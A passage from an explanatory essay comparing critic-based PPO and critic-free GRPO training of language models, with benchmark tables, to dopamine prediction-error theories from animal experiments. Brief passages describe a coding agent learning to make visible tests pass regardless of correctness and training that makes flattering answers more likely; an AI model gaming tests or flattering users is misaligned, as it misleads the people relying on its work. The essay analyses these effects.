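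*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explains why critics do especially badly on long reasoning. The ByteDance researchers were training a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on competition maths. Under ordinary PPO, the model's responses got much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the collapse to the common practice of initializing the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model is trained only on finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a critic, it therefore gives higher estimates as the response gets longer, whatever the response contains. Each rise is a positive TD error, and a token's advantage adds up the errors that come after it, so early tokens get the most undeserved credit. The language model learned to favour short responses and stopped reasoning at length.

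The critic's training made things worse. With λ at 0.95, the real reward contributed almost nothing to the training targets for early tokens, so the critic was learning mostly from its own later guesses. Barto's defence of bootstrapping, that each later guess includes more real data, is weak here because the only real data may be thousands of guesses away.

Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed version of the model until its predictions were good. They then set λ = 1 for the critic, so that it learned directly from final scores, and kept λ = 0.95 for the policy to limit variance. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy rose from 5.6% to 41.9% with the best setting for the policy, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. Allowing longer responses widened the gap to 48.8% against 38.9%. Outside maths, training with the repaired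 critic gave slightly worse results than GRPO on a graduate-level science test and slightly better results on programming problems.

### Repaired critics in 2025

Others got good results with less effort. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open project, used plain PPO with a separate critic that was updated 12 times for each batch of responses. It set λ to 1 for everything, so the critic supplied a baseline but no bootstrapping. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), the model took a tenth as many training steps to perform about as well as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone.

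ByteDance then built on its earlier repairs in *VAPO* (2025), which added a λ that rises with response length and several changes unrelated to critics. All the models in this comparison started from the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported it | 47 |
| DAPO, a critic-free method | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
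| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |

The last three rows show how much the score depends on the details. A developer who left out only the pretraining would have concluded that critics don't work. But the critic doesn't account for all of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers and scored 54 without that extra term.

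Other comparisons conflict. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, cites a project on logic puzzles in which PPO clearly beat GRPO, and others that did well with GRPO. *R-Search* (2025) trained models to look things up while reasoning and found that GRPO generally outperformed PPO, particularly with larger models and harder questions. It attributed the difference to PPO's critic, which was unstable early in training and needed time to warm up. That matches the ByteDance diagnosis and suggests that some of these experiments compared GRPO with a version of PPO whose critic was badly prepared.

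### Training agents on single responses

The renewed interest in 2026 is largely due to agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results. One attempt at a coding task can take hundreds of turns, and attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length. GRPO can't calculate any advantages until the slowest attempt in the group has finished. Until then, either processors sit idle or the trainer updates the model on other data, which leaves the finished attempts out of date because they came from an older version of the model. With a critic, the trainer can use each attempt as soon as it ends.

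In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in this way, with one attempt per prompt. It scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, where it could run Python code, and fixed 29.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. GRPO reached 93.5% and 27.0%. The GRPO runs that reached 93.5% also used the researchers' stricter clipping rule, while standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, with a best AIME score of 84.2%. So most of the improvement over standard GRPO came from clipping, and using single attempts with a critic added a few points.

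Their critic was still fragile. They had to update it twice for every update to the model and freeze its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Without the freezing, the AIME score fell to 90.6%. ByteDance's VAPO recipe collapsed after about 90 steps in their setup. But when they replaced the critic with an average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the score was only 79.8%, so a learned forecast worked much better than a record of past results.

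They also tested how quickly a model adjusts when the reward changes. A judge first rewarded cute writing, then a melodramatic teenage style, then a classical one. Rewards recovered quickly after each switch with a critic, but more slowly with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still included scores from before the switch.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the causes of instability using 1,460 maths problems that their model could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100% on these, but ordinary PPO collapsed. One cause was that the critic sometimes predicted values below 0 or above 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. Restricting its predictions to that range made training stable. Another problem was the common practice of dividing advantages by their standard deviation across a batch. As a model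 approaches perfect scores, its advantages should shrink towards zero, but the division scales the remaining noise back up to full size.

They also found that the way researchers check critics can be misleading. When λ is below 1, the critic's training targets include its own earlier predictions. Explained variance measured against those targets quickly approached one because the critic had become good at matching its own predictions, but training remained unstable.

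After these repairs, Qi and colleagues compared one response per prompt with a critic against Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, keeping the total number of responses equal. The critic method did better with a small model on about 40,000 maths problems. With two 30-billion-parameter models, it did better on one and about as well on the other. On open-ended prompts that another model graded against a rubric, the critic method learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up.

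A critic can also use information that the model doesn't have. The baseline proof only requires that the baseline not depend on the token the model is about to choose, so a trainer may give the critic the correct answer. Venkatraman and two colleagues at Mistral AI did this with 4-billion-parameter models. Their ordinary critic beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, fell slightly behind it on predicting what programs do, and did much worse on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid more or less required solving the puzzle. When they gave the critic the completed grid, it beat the group average on Sudoku too.

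Their other proposal, TETHER, is a baseline that mixes the group average with the critic's estimate. It starts with the group average alone and gives the critic more weight as its forecasts improve. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried, but worse than the group average on Sudoku. The experiments used small models and gave each method the same number of responses but not the same amount of computation, and training with a critic takes more computation.

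Work on both ideas continues. *Li²SAO* (2026) combines group comparisons with a critic for coding agents. *TPPO* (2026) trains a critic to model how the value changes along a response, which gave more accurate value estimates than the standard design.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Most of these studies compared methods at a single *batch size*, the number of responses that go into each update. Wei and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, suspected this was why the results conflicted. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the type of task. Both methods used the same rule for updating the policy and differed in how they calculated advantages.

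The table shows average scores, in percent, on five maths benchmarks and on two benchmarks of computer-terminal tasks. The column headings give the weight, also in percent, that PPO puts on the actual outcome at the first token of a long response. A lower weight means more bootstrapping.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, 0.005% | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
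| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO leads at small batch sizes, by as much as 5.9 points on the terminal tasks. At a batch size of 2,048, all the methods are within 0.6 points of one another on those tasks. In maths, GRPO overtakes the PPO version that bootstraps most and matches the other two.

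Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions that have nothing to do with each other. On average, it is approximately

c/√(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν is the amount of noise in the estimate, and c is the match that would remain if the batch were so large that the noise averaged out. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers ν, but it also lowers c.

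Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With a batch of 100, the formula gives 0.16 for GRPO and 0.24 for PPO. With a batch of 10,000, it gives 0.85 for GRPO and 0.76 for PPO. The two values are equal at a batch size of about 4,300.

They checked this account on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula closely predicted the measured cosines. Noise increased with the number of actions per attempt, and so did the batch size GRPO needed. On the pendulum, GRPO led the heavily bootstrapped PPO at every batch size when attempts were 5 actions long. To lead, it needed batches of 256 for attempts of 25 actions and 65,536 for attempts of 200. In the hardest version of the running task, PPO with light bootstrapping still led at the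 largest batch size they tried.

This helps explain the earlier study by de Oliveira and colleagues, who applied GRPO to five classic control tasks. PPO with a critic did much better than every critic-free method on all of them except balancing a pole on a cart, which has short episodes and simple dynamics. But the researchers collected only eight attempts at a time, and Wei and colleagues would expect a critic to help most with so few. They also grouped attempts that ran in parallel, whether or not these had started from similar positions, so the group average was a cruder baseline than it is for responses to the same prompt. PPO also used a different discount factor from the critic-free methods, which matters because none of those methods learned the running task until the researchers lowered their discount factor.

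Which method needs less computation also depends on scale. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 slightly outscored GRPO with a batch of 512 and used an estimated 91 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 342 for GRPO. Including the roughly 50 hours needed to pretrain the critic, PPO would still use less than half as much time. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. Developers with plenty of computing power may therefore have little reason to use a critic, unless each attempt uses a lot of resources.

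The terminal results are less certain than the maths results. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal model only once, so their error margins cover variation between evaluations but not between training runs. They also let the critic see the hidden tests that graded the agent. This kind of extra information made little difference to the final scores in maths, but they did not run the same check on the terminal tasks.

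These newer critics depend much less on bootstrapping than the ones in early PPO, which matters for the dopamine comparison. In the recipes from ByteDance, Hou and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, Venkatraman and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, the critic learns from final scores rather than from its own later forecasts. Bootstrapping remains, if at all, only in the policy's advantages. In the control tasks, removing it there as well hardly changed the scores compared with light bootstrapping, but having a separate forecast for each situation helped.

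### What developers use now

GRPO and its relatives are still the usual choice in open projects, but at least one large model from 2026 was trained with a critic. The Chinese company Z.ai used the method of Hou and colleagues to train GLM-5.2 on agent tasks. GLM-5.2 is an open model with 750 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active per token. ByteDance had already used its repaired PPO in 2025 to train an internal model, for which Yuan and colleagues reported an AIME score of 74.

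Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally don't publish the algorithms they use to train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether the current versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini were trained with a critic. Any argument about their behaviour that assumes either method relies on a guess.

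## Which parts of the prediction-error account survive without a critic?

In GRPO, learning still depends on the difference between outcome and expectation, and a single number still reaches every connection. GRPO drops the learned predictor and the moment-by-moment errors, and with them secondary reinforcement in Barto's sense. This makes it closer to the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning from 1972 than to the later TD account of dopamine.

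### Expectation by sampling

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner devised the 1972 theory mainly to explain blocking. In their rule, each cue has a strength V, which is how much reward the animal has come to expect from it. After a trial that ends with reward R, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α(R − ΣV)

where α is a learning rate and the sum covers all the cues present. If a light has already reached a strength of 1 and the food is worth 1, adding a tone gives an error of 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the animal learns nothing about the tone. If the light and the tone each reached 1 separately, presenting them together before a single portion of food gives 1 − 2 = −1, and both lose strength until they settle at 0.5.

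The review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes the dopamine response to reward as fully implementing the crucial term of this rule, the difference in the brackets. In one experiment that Nasser and colleagues discuss, monkeys saw a new cue, A, with a cue that already predicted juice, and another new cue, B, with a cue that was also new. The same juice followed both pairs. When the experimenters later showed A and B separately, dopamine neurons responded strongly to B but not to A, the blocked cue.

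Dr. GRPO's advantage, reward minus the group average, has the same form as the difference in the brackets. As Lambert points out, the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same prompt, so a score of 0.9 gets a negative advantage in a group that averages 0.95. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

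But the expectation has a different source. In Rescorla and Wagner's model, the animal learns what to expect after the light from earlier trials, and each error corrects that expectation. A GRPO trainer has the model attempt the same prompt eight times, averages the scores, and discards the average after the update. The error affects the expected reward only by changing the policy. If the developers made the grading stricter, the next group average would reflect it. If the average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.2, an animal with a learning rate of 0.1 would still overestimate it by about 0.2 ten trials later.

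The group average also never becomes a better estimator. With eight responses and a true success rate of 25%, it is typically off by about 0.15 at both the start and the end of training. A critic can improve with experience, and it can predict the score on a new problem without any attempts at it. So the group average provides an expectation specific to each prompt, but it isn't the learned predictor that the dopamine account requires.

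### Blocking without cues

In a classical blocking experiment, the food comes whatever the animal does. GRPO would learn nothing from this experiment, because identical rewards give zero advantages. The light would therefore never acquire the strength that blocks learning about the tone. If the food came at random, some responses would earn higher rewards by chance, but the resulting updates would cancel on average.

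The closest equivalent in GRPO involves actions instead of cues. Suppose a model already solves a certain kind of problem every time, and some of its solutions now end with an unnecessary double-check. All eight responses score 1, so training doesn't reinforce the double-check, just as the animal learned nothing about the tone. The two cases differ when success is uncertain. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, an animal learns to associate a useless tone with a reward it doesn't yet expect. GRPO, however, reinforces a useless double-check in correct solutions and discourages it in wrong ones, and these effects cancel out on average.

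### A running average in the midbrain

Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, measured what dopamine neurons use as the expectation. Monkeys chose when to look at a target, and their timing determined how much they got to drink. The best time to look changed about every 100 trials. For 50 neurons, Bayer and Glimcher calculated how much the current reward and each of the previous ten contributed to the firing that followed. The current reward had a large positive weight, and the previous six or seven had negative weights that were closer to zero for older rewards.

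An animal would produce this pattern if it updated a single expectation by V ← V + α(R − V). With α at 0.5, V is half of the last reward, plus a quarter of the one before, plus an eighth of the one before that, and so on. The closest critic-free method is therefore REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as its baseline. GRPO gives equal weight to the rewards from several attempts by the same version of the model, but an animal can't make several attempts from the same moment.

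The expectation reflected in the neurons' firing also did not depend on when the monkey had looked. An average over all recent trials predicted the firing better than an average over only trials with similar delays. This is at least consistent with a policy-gradient baseline, which must not depend on the action the learner chose.

The prediction-error account fits disappointing outcomes less well. Dopamine firing tracked the error when rewards were better than expected, but it stayed at zero for outcomes well below expectation, however large the shortfall. GRPO's advantages have no such floor, and they always add up to zero within a group. Part of the asymmetry may come from measuring the firing rate, which can't fall below zero. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* recommends taking the full length of the pause in firing into account.

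### How the error moves, and why GRPO's doesn't

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a trial as a single event. TD learning divides it into moments, which lets the prediction error move from the reward to earlier moments. In an example trial, a cue is followed by a delay and then a reward of 1. The estimates V(cue) and V(delay) start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The cue comes without warning, so the expected reward just before it stays at 0.

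On the first trial, the only error is 1 − 0 = 1 at the reward, which raises V(delay) to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the start of the delay is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises V(cue) to 0.25, and the error at the reward falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, an error of 0.25 occurs as soon as the cue appears.

| Trial | Cue appears | Delay begins | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
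| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The prediction errors in each row add up to 1. Learning moves the error from the reward to the cue but doesn't reduce the total, because nothing predicts the cue.

The next table gives the advantages in a correct response under Dr. GRPO as the model gets better at a problem.

| Correct answers | First token | Middle token | Last token |
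|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In critic-free training, the signal shrinks as success becomes certain, which matches the way the dopamine response to juice fades as the juice becomes predictable. But the signal shrinks equally at every token and, unlike the dopamine response, never moves earlier.

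GRPO credits the first token sooner than one-step TD learning would. In the TD example, the cue produced no error until the third trial, and with a thousand steps between the cue and the reward, the first error at the cue would take a thousand trials. GRPO credits the opening of a response the first time the response succeeds, but it gives every other token in the response the same credit.

With or without a critic, a language model would have no lasting equivalent of the dopamine burst at the cue. The prompt corresponds to the cue, and it arrives before the model has done anything that training could reinforce. Once the model always succeeds, an accurate critic assigns a value of 1 from the prompt onward, so every TD error in the response is zero. Training with a critic differs from critic-free training while success is still uncertain, because the critic's value estimate can rise after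 a particular step that improves the odds.

Recordings from dopamine neurons do show such changes within a trial. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which monkeys' neurons closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and its prediction. This difference was largest in the middle of the sequence. When a reward comes late, the neurons pause at the usual reward time and fire when the reward arrives. In GRPO, a correct answer that takes a thousand tokens longer than usual gets the same advantage as one of the usual length. The original formula spreads that advantage more thinly over the tokens, but no token gets a signal that marks the delay.

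### What can become reinforcing

Ivan Pavlov described a dog that had learned to expect food at the sound of a metronome. His assistant then showed the dog a black square followed by the metronome, without food, and after ten pairings the dog salivated at the square. Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't explain this, because there was no food to learn from. TD learning can explain it, because its error includes the value of the metronome as well as any food. If V(metronome) is 1 and V(square) is 0, the start of the metronome gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which raises V(square).

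The same step determines whether a language model's intermediate achievement can reinforce the actions that led to it. For example, a coding agent makes an edit that gets the visible tests to pass, and a critic's estimate of the agent's chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent then submits the wrong file and scores 0.

- With one-step TD errors, the edit gets 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5 and the submission gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.
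- With a critic at λ = 1, the edit gets 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 and the submission gets −0.8.
- With Dr. GRPO and a group average of 0.3, both get −0.3.

Only the one-step method reinforces the edit in an attempt that ends in failure. Secondary reinforcement therefore depends on bootstrapping, and a critic used only as a baseline doesn't produce that reinforcement. The newer training recipes for language models bootstrap very little, so bringing back the critic restores less of the dopamine account than it might seem to.

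GRPO can still teach an agent to make tests pass. Over many groups, edits that make tests pass appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so they become more likely. The agent may then make the same kind of edit in new tasks where the tests are irrelevant, because the training changed weights that the tasks share. An observer might reasonably say that the agent values passing tests, but GRPO has no process in which passing tests would itself strengthen further behaviour.

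If passing tests stopped predicting reward, a bootstrapping critic would continue to reinforce edits that make tests pass until its estimates caught up. GRPO would stop reinforcing them immediately, although the model would keep the habit until training penalized it.

A developer can also reward intermediate steps directly, as *DeepSeekMath* did in one experiment. In animal-learning terms, this is closer to primary reinforcement, because the score comes from outside the learner's own value estimates.

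### One number for every weight

The broadcast signal survives in an extreme form. GRPO uses one advantage for every weight and every token in a response, while a TD error changes from moment to moment. Schultz, Dayan and Montague saw that a learner relying on the dopamine signal may credit the wrong thing, and this drawback is therefore even greater with GRPO.

Individual weights still change by different amounts. Trainers calculate exactly how each weight affected the probability of the response, whereas the change at a synapse depends only on local activity and dopamine.

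The dopamine signal may also be less uniform than the analogy assumes. In rats, a higher recent rate of reward reduces the dopamine response to the next reward, as expected if dopamine signals a prediction error. But *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that the response depends on a longer stretch of past experience in some regions of the striatum than in others, so there seem to be several baselines rather than one.

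### Does removing the critic change what the model learns?

The baseline proof shows that Dr. GRPO and a critic that serves only as a baseline give the same expected update, apart from a constant factor. If two copies of a model were trained on the same prompts and rewards, one with such a critic and the other with Dr. GRPO, they should have nearly the same weights throughout training, and so the same dispositions, as long as the batches were large enough and the steps small enough.

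This is a good reason to doubt any explanation of a chatbot's habits that relies only on the missing critic. If flattering answers get higher scores, both methods will make flattery more likely, and by the same amount on average. But the argument assumes idealized conditions, and real training differs from them in four ways.

**Bootstrapping from a wrong estimate** changes the expected update, so the model can learn something the reward never favoured, such as the short reasoning in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. *VinePPO* found that PPO's critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa. Its estimates reached only 65% accuracy, compared with 70–90% for estimates from fresh continuations. The critic's errors also grew in the later steps of a solution, perhaps because early steps are more like the training data and the critic could rely on memorization.

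With a finite number of samples, two baselines that give the same expected update can still lead to different results. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. With a baseline of −1, the bad option's reward minus the baseline is 0 − (−1) = +1, so choosing it makes it more likely. The good option gets +2, which keeps the average update correct. But after an unlucky start, the learner may choose the bad option so often that it hardly ever tries the good one. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of simulated runs got stuck like this.

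Noise alone doesn't explain the effect. In a test with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues also compared two baselines that made the updates equally noisy. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, while some with the lower one settled on the option worth 0.7. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that baselines may help more by keeping the learner from committing too early than by reducing variance.

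These results mainly concern natural policy gradient, a variant that takes much larger steps when the learner chooses an unlikely action. Chung and colleagues saw similar patterns in simulations with ordinary policy gradients, but they also proved a more reassuring result for the two-option case. It's unclear how much of this applies to language models.

If it does carry over, a critic could affect training before it has learned anything. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model initially gives negative values to most tokens. By Chung and colleagues' reasoning, a baseline that is too low would at first make most sampled responses more likely, good or bad, unless the trainer recentres the advantages, as many do, whereas a group average is centred from the start. But the same guide cites evidence that starting the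 critic from the reward model can greatly improve the first updates.

The original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This changes the objective, so even the expected update differs from that of a critic-based method. With rewards of 0 and 1, the effect is a moderate shift in emphasis between easy and hard prompts. It can be much larger with continuous scores because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude. If two responses score 0.501 and 0.499, the division gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for two responses that score 1 and 0. A reward model's slight preference for one phrasing over another could then affect the update as much as the difference between a good answer and a useless one. The division is a detail of GRPO that a developer can remove without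 adding a critic.

A language model generates its own training data, so small differences early on may grow: a bad update leads to worse samples, which can lead to more bad updates. Wei and colleagues caution that their analysis compares update directions for a fixed policy, and that PPO and GRPO may follow different paths over many updates. But two GRPO runs with different random seeds may also follow different paths. To attribute a disposition to the missing critic, a researcher would have to show that runs with and without a critic differ more than repeated runs of the same method do. Benchmark scores aren't enough to show this, because two models can solve the same number of maths problems and still treat users differently.

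### The discarded critic

Even PPO-trained chatbots usually run without their critics. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most developers deployed only the policy and either didn't save the critic or didn't release it. Barto's actor likewise selects actions without its critic.

Liu and colleagues kept the critic and used it to guide text generation. Before choosing each token, their program explored several possible continuations, scored the partial texts with the critic, and favoured tokens that led to high-scoring ones. In one test, the model had to continue a negative text in a positive way. Given "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the policy alone favoured the word "bad", while the search led to "person" and a positive ending. Across the test, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points. In a separate test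 it reduced the toxicity of the model's output by 34%, and it raised a chatbot's win rate in human evaluations by 5 points.

The search also did better than training longer with PPO. So the critic, which developers had been deleting, contained useful information that the policy was not fully using. A language model may still form value estimates inside the policy network, but whether it does is a separate question from whether it has a critic.

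An animal doesn't discard its predictor when it finishes learning. Bayer and Glimcher's monkeys had practised their task extensively, yet their dopamine neurons still computed the prediction error on rewarded trials. The size of the error on one trial had no systematic relation to how the monkeys changed their timing on the next. They made their largest adjustments after unrewarded trials, when the neurons' firing no longer reflected the history of rewards.

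## Does the brain itself learn through a critic?

Bayer and Glimcher's results raise the possibility that an animal has a critic but learns some actions without it. Neuroscientists have studied what information dopamine carries far more than how it trains actions, although the latter matters more for a comparison with language models.

### Value or a change in value

Dopamine can come in short bursts, but it can also climb over several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Some researchers took this climb as a sign that dopamine carries value itself, since the expected reward rises as the reward gets closer. But a TD error can also climb if the value estimate rises in increasingly large steps. Without discounting, estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

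Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*, distinguished value from TD error by putting mice in a virtual corridor that led to a reward and sometimes teleporting them forward. If a jump raises the estimated value from 0.2 to 0.8, the value stays high, whereas the TD error spikes to 0.6 and falls back. Dopamine activity behaved like a change in value, both in the cell bodies and in the striatum. This is good evidence against the idea that dopamine encodes value itself, but weaker evidence that it encodes the TD error in particular, because other quantities also jump when a reward suddenly gets closer.

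### Learning backwards from the reward

A TD learner starts from a cue and predicts what will follow. An animal could also start from the reward and search its memory for whatever came before it more often than chance. This might be easier, because most animals encounter many more sights and sounds than rewards. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a learning algorithm called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor") in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their account, a burst of dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning.

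Suppose a tone sounds ten times and a drop of sugar follows each time, but ten more drops arrive with no tone. The chance of sugar after a tone is 100%, while a tone came before only 50% of the drops. ANCCR learns the second figure, which looks backward from the sugar, and converts it into a forecast with Bayes' rule. There were twice as many drops as tones, so the forecast is 0.5 × 20/10 = 1, or 100%.

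Jeong and her co-authors devised eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. The table gives six of the tests, with the TD predictions as the team derived them.

| Test in mice | TD error | ANCCR | Dopamine release |
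|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar arrives at random times, to mice new to it | response shrinks slightly | response grows | grew in every mouse |
| The wait since the last drop was longer | smaller response | larger response | larger response |
| Delay from cue to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | cue response falls | little change | no significant change |
| Sugar stops coming | cue response disappears along with licking | cue response persists | persisted after licking stopped |
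| A cue comes while the mouse waits for sugar from the last one | dip | small burst | small burst |
| Experimenters suppress dopamine between a second cue and the sugar | response to the first cue turns negative | response to the first cue is positive | positive in every mouse |

The growing response to random sugar looks like the hardest result for the TD account to explain. A prediction error should never exceed the response to a reward that the animal didn't expect at all. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably weren't just slow to learn that sugar is good.

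In the 1997 simulations, the signal moves backward from the reward to the cue. This shift did not appear in one of the other tests, but Amo and colleagues reported it in mice in the same year as that test, in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*. So laboratories disagree about the data as well as the theory.

Most of the TD predictions also depend on what the animal takes its current situation to be, which nobody can observe. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions might reconcile the theory with the results. They regard this as a weakness of TD models, since a theory is hard to refute if its proponents can assume anything about an animal's internal states.

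### The TD reply

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment in which the assumptions about internal states make a visible difference. They taught mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B led to nothing. Then they gave the mice extra water between these trials, without warning in one group and signalled by a new odour, C, in another.

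Odour A predicted water as well as before, and in both groups it came before half of all rewards. A purely backward measure is therefore the same for the two groups. So is the textbook measure of contingency, the chance of water with the odour minus the chance without it, which fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both. But the mice that got extra water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In the mice that smelled odour C before the extra water, licking after odour A didn't change significantly and the dopamine response fell much less.

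The TD error explains this because it depends on what the mouse expects just before odour A arrives. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that odour A raises the value estimate to 0.6. If the estimate was 0.1 beforehand, the error is +0.5. When free water may arrive at any moment, the estimate before the odour is higher, say 0.3, and the error falls to +0.3. When another odour always comes before the extra water, that water is at least a few seconds away, so discounting keeps the earlier estimate down to perhaps 0.15 and the error is +0.45.

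This works only if the model represents the time between trials suitably. A TD model that doesn't represent that time predicts no change in either group, and one in which the mouse times everything perfectly predicts nearly the same drop in both. In the model that fit best, the mouse gradually became more confident that the next trial was about to start. This model also explained why mice in the free-water group stopped licking after odour B and slowly began again.

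This is the flexibility that Jeong and colleagues criticized. To address the criticism, the researchers trained small artificial neural networks on the same odours and rewards, using only TD errors. The networks developed internal states much like those in the hand-built model and reproduced the main results. This makes the assumption less arbitrary, although it doesn't show that mice represent the task in the same way.

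*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue, concluded that the results reaffirm the TD account. Supporters of ANCCR disagree. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, the mice may have treated odours A and C as partly the same, because both came before water. Every reward in the announced-water group would then still have followed "an odour", which would preserve the response to odour A. That is plausible, and if so, ANCCR must also assume something about how the mouse represents its situation.

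Other experiments favour the backward account. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024) trained rats on two cues, each predicting a different food, and then also delivered one of the foods without its cue. A standard reinforcement learning model didn't easily explain the dopamine responses, and a model that learns causes explained them better. Qian and colleagues reply that the standard model may have lacked the right states for the time between trials.

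*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports a result that is harder for TD models to explain. Across many conditions, mice learned from each experience in proportion to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets a reward every minute and another gets one every ten minutes, the second learns about ten times as much from each reward, so both learn about the same amount in an hour. An ordinary TD model has a fixed learning rate, so the mouse with more rewards should learn more. Someone could add a learning rate that depends on the interval, but this dependence doesn't follow from the TD equation, whereas it does follow from ANCCR.

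Researchers also disagree about how to infer an animal's expectations from its behaviour. Both sides use licking before a reward as a guide to what a mouse has learned. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues that licking in these experiments follows the dopamine response to the cue more closely than the cue's value. If so, the match between licking and dopamine is weaker evidence about learning than it seems. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* objects more broadly that models descended from Rescorla and Wagner's predict the strength of an association but don't specify how it leads to behaviour.

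The two theories have a lot in common that matters for the comparison with AI. In both, the animal learns from experience to expect reward, and ANCCR even includes prediction errors about how often events occur. They differ on bootstrapping, in which each moment's prediction is used to train the previous moment's. ANCCR does without it. So the evidence that brains have a learned predictor of reward is much stronger than the evidence that they bootstrap.

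### Errors about things that don't matter

Other researchers accept that dopamine carries prediction errors but question whether those errors are only about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, exposed 14 rats to pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D. No reward or punishment followed any cue, so a TD error for reward should have been zero throughout. But each cue caused a burst of dopamine at first. The bursts shrank with repetition, and they shrank faster for B and D, which A and C predicted.

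The early bursts could have been a response to novelty, so the researchers reversed the order of the cues in five more rats. B and D were familiar by then, but the response to them returned as soon as they appeared without another cue before them. This suggests that dopamine reflects how predictable an event is, even when the event has no value.

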